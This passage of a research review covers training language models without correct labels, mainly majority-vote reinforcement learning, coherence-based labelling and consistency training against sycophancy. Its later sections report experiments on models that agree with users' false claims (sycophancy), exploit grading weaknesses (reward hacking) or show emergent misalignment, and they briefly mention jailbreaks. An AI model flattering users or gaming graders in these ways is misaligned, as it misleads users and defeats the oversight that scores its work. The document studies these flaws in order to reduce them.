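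Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. After each change it resolves any contradictions, then keeps the new labels if the score has risen. It sometimes keeps labels that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the base model on the final labels. The next table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with that of other methods. For Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better of two responses, a single person supplied the reference label for each pair.

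| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Majority of ten GPT-4o answers | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

Training on ICM's labels nearly matched training on correct labels for maths, and did better than training on the single human judgements for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as an assistant trained with human labels. The ICM-based assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on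 maths and code.

In theory, this should work if the base model is good enough. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that search for the set of answers to which a model assigns the highest joint probability. They prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. They acknowledge that a high bound doesn't show that coherence works better than other methods in practice. The result also implies that coherence is not an independent check on what the model learned from its training text. If the text contains several false beliefs that support one another, answers that repeat all of them may be highly coherent.

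Qiu and colleagues give an example in which coherence revealed errors that individual judgements missed. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and wrong solutions designed to convince. A much smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probability more than deceptive ones did. It is unclear whether this method would also reveal ordinary mistakes.

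### Limits of coherence

ICM needs its check for contradictions because labelling every statement "true" makes the labels easy to predict from one another. Without the check, ICM labelled everything "true" almost every time on Alpaca, though rarely on TruthfulQA. ICM also can't recover a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

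The TruthfulQA result bears most directly on truthfulness, but it is less impressive than it looks. Wen and colleagues describe the rule for contradictions as "two different answers cannot both be true". But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule relied on the answer key, because it required all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false ones to share the other. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that knows London is a capital can reject it, and under the rule it must then reject the other three as well. The maths result doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see that two numerical answers differ without knowing which is right.

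Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. A developer without correct labels would have no way to know when to stop. A simpler method, which feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples and removes contradictions, achieved 91–99% of the gain from training on correct labels. But when the training set grew from 2,000 to roughly 30,000 examples, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the simpler methods mostly failed to improve or collapsed to 50–55%.

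All of these tests used questions with definite answers, where truth was a prominent feature of the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed those advantages. They tested several related methods, though not ICM itself. These included contrast-consistent search and *bootstrapping*, which reuses a model's predictions as examples. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. On political claims, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts.

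The researchers also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A well-calibrated method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but the methods were often about equally confident in both. Their shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct.

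## Reinforcement learning on the model's own majority vote

A majority vote can also supply the reward in *reinforcement learning*, where a model generates answers, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For maths problems, the scoring rule usually checks answers against an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a majority vote. They call this *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, though without the correct answers.

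For each question, the model generates 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The model then trains on half of the 64, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for each that doesn't. The process repeats with the updated model, which generates new answers to determine a new label.

All 64 answers come from one wording of the question, so TTRL rewards stability across repeated samples. Whether the model would answer a rewording in the same way has no effect on the reward. *Co-Rewarding* adds agreement across wordings. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a study of rewards that need no labels, list it as Co-Reward and give its formula. If $x$ is the original question, $x'$ a rewording and $\text{maj}$ the winner of the vote on each, an answer $y$ earns

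$$r(y)=\mathbf 1[y=\text{maj}(x)]+\mathbf 1[y=\text{maj}(x')]$$

where each term is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose Sydney wins the vote on one wording of the question about Australia's capital and Canberra wins on the other. Both answers earn 1, so training favours neither over the other. If Sydney wins both votes, it earns 2 and Canberra earns nothing. The second vote therefore protects against errors that depend on the wording, but not against a misconception that survives rewording.

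Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on two American maths competitions (AIME, the harder one, and AMC), on MATH-500, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Accuracy before and after training, in per cent, was:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
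| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in maths were large, and on MATH-500 they came close to those from training on the correct answers. The gains on GPQA were much smaller, and one model got slightly worse.

### How a wrong majority wins the next vote

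Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, with the other 30% scattered over many rare answers. The wrong answer will probably win the vote and earn the reward, which makes it more common in the next vote. He and colleagues work out how much more common. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty before the next vote, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

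$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same factor, and all the other answers shrink in proportion. With a factor of 2, the probabilities in per cent become:

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 57 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 73 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 96 | 2 | 2 |

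With 64 samples, the right answer has about a 15% chance of beating the wrong one in the first vote. If it does, by the same arithmetic, it then leads 46% to 31%. If it loses, its chance of beating the wrong answer in the second vote is below 0.1%.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, turn this into a proposition. Their paper introduces CoVo, a rival training method, and the proposition explains what they think is wrong with majority voting. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the answer that the model favours most. If only the winner of each vote earns a reward, $p^*$ tends to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is true. A small update with step size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of $p^*$ by about

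$$\Delta\log p^*\approx\eta\,p^*\,\lVert\nabla\log p^*\rVert^2$$

The last factor is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly $p^*$ responds to changes in the model. The right-hand side is positive as long as $p^*$ is between 0 and 1, so $p^*$ keeps rising toward 1. Like MedGemma's agreement loss, the formula doesn't include the correct answer.

The proof assumes that the model's most likely answer wins every vote, which is realistic only if that answer has a clear lead or there are many samples. It also assumes small training steps and a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Finally, it gives every possible answer its own parameter, so training on one question does not affect any other. In a real model, all questions share the same weights, which makes a large difference to the results. He et al. prove a similar theorem that keeps a penalty but assumes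 that the same answer wins every round.

### Lock-in during real training

The most detailed evidence on individual questions comes from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *The Race Is Decided Early!* They trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and counted a question as locked in once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and in those sets, no other answer overtook the locked-in answer on any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

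When two answers start close together, sampling noise in the first few votes largely decides which one wins. In a simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the answer that started second won 30% of the time, and in most runs the lead changed for the last time long before lock-in. For a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable number, Hwang and colleagues prove that

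$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx P\bigl(\bar\sigma Y>\text{gap}/\sqrt{\eta}\bigr)$$

Here $Y$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution, $\bar\sigma$ is the accumulated noise in the votes, and the gap is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds. Larger training steps therefore give the runner-up a better chance of winning.

In a real network, training that makes unpopular answers less likely also changes the probabilities of the two leading answers, sometimes by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between answers before training and used them to predict which answer would win. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, even when up to 64 questions shared the trained weights. When the vote on a question is close, whether the model settles on a correct or incorrect answer therefore depends partly on chance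 in the first votes and partly on links between answers that are unrelated to correctness.

He et al. tested a related reward, which favours answers the model generates with high confidence, on 25 maths problems. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on one problem at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

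The same researchers trained a model on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding answers that matched its own majority vote. At first the model improved as fast as one trained on the correct answers, or faster. Later, its answers agreed more and more with the vote while its accuracy on three competition tests fell. Tuning the training settings delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shafayat and colleagues that had already documented this pattern. A model can collapse by giving the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem and so always agrees with the majority vote.

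Collapse also depended on the number of training questions. In runs of 600 steps, it occurred with sets of 512 or more questions but not with sets of 32 or 128. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 questions from three random starting points and got the same result each time. They suggest a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

But using a small training set doesn't prevent lock-in on the training questions. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, every majority label was wrong, and the answers were converging on those labels. Yet accuracy rose on AIME and AMC, which were not part of the training. A developer who tested this model only on new questions would see the improvement but miss the stable errors on the 32 training questions.

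*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty. TTRL's gains are correspondingly smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level, from 25.9% to 71.2%, and by 17 points on the hardest, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

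### How 37% correct labels gave 92% correct rewards

TTRL also improved accuracy on AIME, where most majority labels were wrong at the start. When Zuo and colleagues examined this case with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first votes produced the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. This is because a wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0 if it doesn't match the wrong label, which they call a "lucky hit".

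Take ten sampled answers to a problem whose correct answer is 25. Two of the ten are 12, one is 25, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The label is 12, so the two 12s wrongly earn 1 and the 25 wrongly earns 0. The seven remaining answers rightly earn 0, which makes seven of the ten rewards correct. The second row of the table shows the same question after training has made 12 more common:

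| | Answers of 12 (the label) | Answers of 25 (the truth) | Other wrong answers | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| After lock-in begins | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 10 |

Early in training, the real model's answers were about as scattered as in the first row, with the most common answer making up only 16.6%. When a label is right, all of its rewards are right. So if each question counts equally, about 87% of the rewards on questions with wrong labels must have been correct (0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87% ≈ 92%).

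The untrained model got only about 13% of AIME answers right, so a rule that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, close to the vote's 92%, while teaching the model nothing. In the first row of the table, that rule would have assigned nine of the ten rewards correctly, more than the vote did.

TTRL's training algorithm subtracts the question's average reward, here 0.2, from each reward. Before any rescaling, each 12 gets +0.8, and every other answer, including the correct 25, gets −0.2. Although seven of the ten rewards are correct, training makes 12 more likely and 25 less likely, because the incorrect rewards went to those two answers.

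Lucky hits also become rarer as training makes answers agree. The share of correct rewards stayed above 75% in Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, but it could fall to almost zero in longer runs on the 17,000 problems. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which in practice means that nearly all samples agree on a wrong answer. The base Llama 3.1 8B model collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed above 80% throughout.

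### Why training on wrong labels can still help

Part of the gain from TTRL has little to do with which answer wins the vote. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest level of MATH-500 than on the middle one (25.9% against 36.3%), which suggests that many of its failures had causes other than weak mathematics. On the easiest level, its responses averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments) under a limit of 3,072, and TTRL cut them to 624. A model that learns to finish its solution and state a final answer will score better even if it learns no mathematics. Research cited by He and colleagues attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format.

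Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained models that already followed instructions well and tested them on separate questions. Training on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 76.4% to 78.2%, the same accuracy as training on correct answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a more general explanation. Each training update adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to weights that all questions share. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors from many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

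Suppose each of 100 questions moves the model one unit in the same useful direction, for a total of 100 units. If each question also adds one unit of error in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is about √100 = 10 units long. With 10,000 questions, the useful change would be 10,000 units and the error about 100. But if the errors share a direction, their sum grows as fast as the useful change, and a larger batch doesn't help.

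Wilson and colleagues compared the batch updates computed from majority labels and from correct labels on the same responses, for five models. Even with correct labels, the direction of the update depends on which questions are used. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two updates from correct labels, each computed on a different half of the questions, had a cosine of 0.606 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The cosine between an update from majority labels and one from correct labels was almost the same, at 0.600. After the researchers used Spearman's correction to remove the effect of question sampling, the cosines were between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models, so on average the two kinds of label pushed the model in the same direction.

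In one batch, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Updating the model on the majority answers still made the correct answer more likely on an estimated 82% of them, almost entirely because of what the model learned from the other questions. This explains how a model that He and colleagues trained on 32 wrong labels could improve on other tests.

Random errors in the labels weaken the update without changing its direction. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is

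$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average reward, leaving only the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped at random, the expected update is therefore 40% as strong and points the same way, and the measurements matched this prediction. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share of rewards by a fixed rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed the same way.

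The explanation covers only a single update, and small differences add up over a full run. The researchers found that training on correct answers still gave better majority answers on new questions than training on the majority vote. They also expect majority voting to fail where a model's errors have something in common, as with widespread misconceptions, and where the same questions repeat so often that their errors accumulate. They measured only maths, whereas the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA are widespread misconceptions, so success in maths is weak evidence that majority rewards would make a model more truthful about them.

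### What happens to confidence

These experiments tracked accuracy, the share of samples that agree with the majority answer, and the randomness of the output. They did not measure calibration directly, but treating the majority answer's share of the vote as the model's confidence and comparing it with how often that answer is right gives a rough estimate. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer to an AIME question received 16.6% of the vote on average and was right 37% of the time. By this measure the model was underconfident, so making its answers agree more would at first improve calibration.

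If training continues until all samples agree, confidence is 100% on every question, and the ECE equals the error rate. For a model that gets 40% of AIME questions right, the ECE would be 0.60. On the 32 questions with wrong majorities, confidence was rising towards 100% while all the labels were wrong. The Brier score on such questions approaches 1. On the 17,000 problems, confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions once collapse began. Training on correct answers also made the output less random, but more slowly than training on the majority vote did.

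### Stabilisers that use the model's own signals

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong votes into two kinds: those where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and those where it is right but loses the vote by chance in sampling. More samples fix only the second kind. In the earlier yes/no example, going from five votes to 65 raises the majority's accuracy from 68% to 95% if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but lowers it from 32% to about 5% if the chance is 40%.

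Wang and colleagues argue that errors of the first kind are generally impossible to identify without outside information, because a wrong answer with a large majority looks just as reliable as a right one. Their method therefore targets errors caused by bad luck, making smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. Across six benchmarks and five models, it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

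Other stabilisers also use information that a simple vote discards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of answers to one winner and ignores how the rest were distributed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers when agreement is weak.

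CoVo rewards solutions that settle on their final answer early and keep to it. Zhang and colleagues stop each solution at several points and measure which of the sampled final answers the model then assigns the highest probability. On MMLU, this was the solution's own final answer at an average of 82% of the points in correct solutions, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. The gain over majority voting was small, however. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% with CoVo and 78.2% with voting. If the model has a misconception from the first step, its solution could also settle early on a wrong answer and be rewarded.

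### Checks from outside the model

Liao and colleagues add evidence from a computer program. A second language model translates each solution into Python code and runs it. If the result matches the solution's final answer, that answer gets extra weight in the vote. Suppose four of ten samples say 12 and three say 25, two of the three pass the check, and a checked answer counts five times. Then 25 wins by 11 votes to 4. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

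| Model | AIME, untrained | AIME, majority vote | AIME, with code checks | MATH-500, majority vote | MATH-500, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.0 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

Code checks helped in every case, and they helped more on AIME 2024, the harder test, where wrong majorities are more common. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a gain of five points is one or two questions, and the gains on MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. The code follows the solution's reasoning, so it can catch arithmetic errors, but if the solution is based on a misreading of the problem, the code may repeat the mistake and the wrong answer may pass.

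He et al. list checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as compilers, test suites and proof checkers. These checks don't become less strict as the model improves. He et al. expect rewards based on them to keep working where rewards based on majority votes stop working.

Their own experiment used something weaker, a model that checks its own work on the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check with arithmetic. The model's judgements were unreliable at first, and their accuracy dropped around step 200 as training exploited the checker's mistakes. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

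Most factual answers can't be checked by running code. To check an answer about the capital of Australia, a developer would need a trusted reference or human labels. Liao and colleagues suggest extending their method to search systems, but have tested it only on maths and logic puzzles.

A few labels can still show when to stop, as they did for swarm distillation. Accuracy rises and then falls during majority-vote training, but agreement keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline. If the labelled set has only 100 questions and accuracy is near 50%, however, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is enough to hide the start of a collapse.

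## Consistency training that reduced sycophancy, and consistency training that increased it

A model's answer can change with the question's wording, with chance, and with the user's stated opinion. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's false claim. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that agrees with one user that the food additive MSG is harmful and with another that it is perfectly safe. At least one of those answers is false, so sycophancy is a failure of truthfulness. It also looks like instability, because the answer changes while the facts stay the same.

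However, a model's habit of agreeing with users can also be very stable. The next table shows how two imaginary models might handle a question about the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 48 and 18, the largest number that divides both, which is 6.

| What the user writes | Sycophantic model | Model with a stable error |
|---|---|---|
| What is the GCD of 48 and 18? | 6 | 3 |
| I think the GCD is 6. Is that right? | Yes, 6 | No, 3 |
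| I think the GCD is 8. Is that right? | Yes, 8 | No, 3 |

Training that compares answers between rows penalises the sycophantic model but not the stable error. Training that compares repeated samples within a row may penalise neither, since the sycophantic model can answer "Yes, 8" every time.

### Answering as if the cue were absent

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) compares answers given with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. In *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. The researchers then add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and train the model to still give its original response. They pick the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes correct and the model learns to ignore suggestions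 instead of always rejecting them.

They trained GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 such pairs and tested it on other datasets, always suggesting a wrong answer. Before training, the model chose that answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when nobody suggested it. After BCT, it chose the suggested answer 15.6% of the time, so the effect of the suggestion fell from 23 points to 3. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

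| | With a wrong suggestion | With no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before training | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Trained on its own answers, without cues | 50.2 | 59.9 |
| BCT | 59.0 | 59.4 |

The 11-point gain in the first column is a real gain in truthfulness, but it is about as large as BCT can produce. BCT trains the model to match its own answers to clean prompts and does nothing to improve those answers. In the training data, they were right on 91% of the easy science questions but only 59% of the hardest set. Overall, between a fifth and a quarter of the target answers were wrong, and the model learned to give them even when the prompt contained a cue. If a user had suggested the right answer to one of these questions, training would have taught the model to ignore it. The tests could not show this problem because every answer suggested in them was wrong.

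Training on one kind of cue also reduced the average effect of eight other kinds, from 43 points to 27. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 changed it 50% of the time before training and 17% afterwards.

BCT also reduced, from 27.2% to 15.1%, the share of MMLU responses that argued coherently for a wrong answer suggested by a cue. In one such response, GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock of capital goods could help economic growth because businesses might be investing in newer technology. A human grader could easily reward that reasoning, so Chua and colleagues see consistency as a useful check where correctness is hard to judge.

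The training made the model much harder to sway with an opinion but no less sensitive to wording. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where an even split between two answers is 1 bit. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as for the model trained without cues.

### Matching internal activity instead of answers

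Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on newer models and introduced *activation consistency training* (ACT). ACT compares the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Suppose a clean prompt asks for 2 + 2, and a second prompt adds that a maths expert usually answers 5. Both prompts end in the same words. For each shared token $t$ and each layer $\ell$ of the model, ACT penalises the squared distance between the two sets of numbers:

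$$L=\text{average over }t,\ell\text{ of }\ \lVert h_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{cue}})-h^{0}_{t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activity of the model being trained, and $h^0$ is that of the original model. The loss contains no answer, right or wrong. Before any training, the researchers tested the idea by copying the clean activity into Google's Gemma 2 2B while it read prompts with cues. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

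The next table shows how often each model avoided a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions, both in per cent:

| Model | Avoids suggestion, before | After BCT | After ACT | Accuracy, before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
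| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods worked well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, the strongest model, BCT gained three points, while ACT made no clear difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Training Gemini on target answers written by the much weaker GPT-3.5 reduced its accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

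Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't. When they trained models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a refusal, they used only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. They describe no similar filter for wrong answers in the sycophancy training, and they contrast their approach with an earlier one that did not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

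Neither study measured calibration. In theory, BCT should bring a model's confidence under a cue close to its confidence on the clean prompt. Suppose the original model answers 6 in 70% of samples and 3 in the other 30%. If $p$ is the probability of 6 under the cue, the expected training loss is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. Training on a majority vote would push $p$ towards 1 instead. The targets also stay fixed during training, so the model can't reduce the loss by giving every question the same answer, as MedGemma did. In practice, though, BCT may narrow the range of a model's responses, as Irpan and colleagues suspect it did in their jailbreak experiments.

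### 108 models with deliberate flaws

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested consistency training on models that already behave badly. The researchers used further training to give open models a known flaw, producing 108 flawed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each. They then applied consistency training and measured whether the flaw became more or less common.

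To induce sycophancy, they used about 20 GCD problems in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then tested the models on problems where the user proposed a wrong answer, such as 8 for the GCD of 48 and 18. On average, the models agreed with 78% of the wrong answers. The other flaws were *reward hacking* (exploiting weaknesses in how a task is graded, such as writing code that works only on the known tests), *emergent misalignment* (broadly harmful behaviour after training on bad advice in one narrow area, here money) and a *spurious correlation* (rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mention ambiance).

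Besides BCT and ACT, the study covered five methods in which the model produces its own training labels:

- It generates three responses and keeps the one in which it is most confident.
- A separate ranking model picks the best of three responses generated in different ways.
- It keeps an answer only if it matches the answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- It revises its own draft.
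- It scores its own response, and the score becomes part of the label.

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but the counts in its tables add up to 682, apparently because the smaller figure includes only half of the BCT and ACT runs. Its text and figures also disagree about some methods. According to the tables, the results were:

| Flaw | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change with ACT (points) | Average change with BCT (points) |
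|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

With the five self-labelling methods, the average change in sycophancy ranged from −1.7 to +7.8 points.

Sycophancy did not necessarily increase in the other 75% of runs, because that figure includes any runs with no change, and a model that already agreed with every wrong answer could not get worse. The 174 runs also started from only 27 flawed models, so they provide much less independent evidence than runs from 174 separate models would. BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance, while ACT did so in only 2 of 20.

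BCT and ACT may also have damaged the models. After training, the models averaged 26% (BCT) and 28% (ACT) on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the self-labelling methods scored about 52%, although another table in the paper gives lower figures. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, BCT and ACT changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points. A badly damaged model might stop hacking rewards because it can no longer do the task, and it would also struggle to correct a user's arithmetic. The judge in the sycophancy test, GPT-4o, had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected", with no option for a muddled response.

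### Do stable flaws grow and brittle ones shrink?

Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each flaw is. Training reinforces bad behaviour that stays the same across the samples or formats a method compares, and tends to remove bad behaviour that varies. They compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and found about ten times as much divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of approval and praise, while the models hacked rewards in many different ways.

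This is suggestive, but GCD problems also allow less variety than the reward-hacking tasks, whether or not a model is sycophantic. The account also fits the largest models poorly. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, but they had only two flawed models of that size to test this on.

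They also prove a result about methods that generate $k$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the chance that a response with score $s$ shows the flaw, and $S_{(k)}$ the highest of the $k$ scores. Then

$$P(\text{chosen response shows the flaw})=E[\eta(S_{(k)})]$$

The highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score. Selecting the highest-scoring response therefore makes a flaw more common if flawed responses are more common at high scores, and rarer if they are more common at low scores. In the first case, a larger $k$ strengthens the effect.

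Suppose half of a model's responses to a user's wrong GCD score high and half score low. It agrees with the user in 80% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones, so a single response agrees 60% of the time. The best of three responses is a high-scoring one with probability 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and it agrees with probability

$$0.875\times0.8+0.125\times0.4=0.75$$

With the 80% and 40% swapped, the result is 0.45. If the rate of agreement is 60% at both scores, selection changes nothing.

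The last case is closest to what the researchers found. In most of their tests, the rate of flawed responses varied by less than ten points between low and high scores, so selection should have had little effect. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, training on a single response per prompt reduced reward hacking by 15–22%, depending on the method, while choosing the best of 16 responses reduced it by only 7–10%.

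Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from a shift in the training labels as a whole. Even without selection, the labels can differ from the model's usual output, for instance because the model revised a draft or always chose the most probable next word. Reward hacking fell further when half of the labels came from the original Llama 3.1 8B, which lacked the flaw, but hardly fell at all when half came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model.

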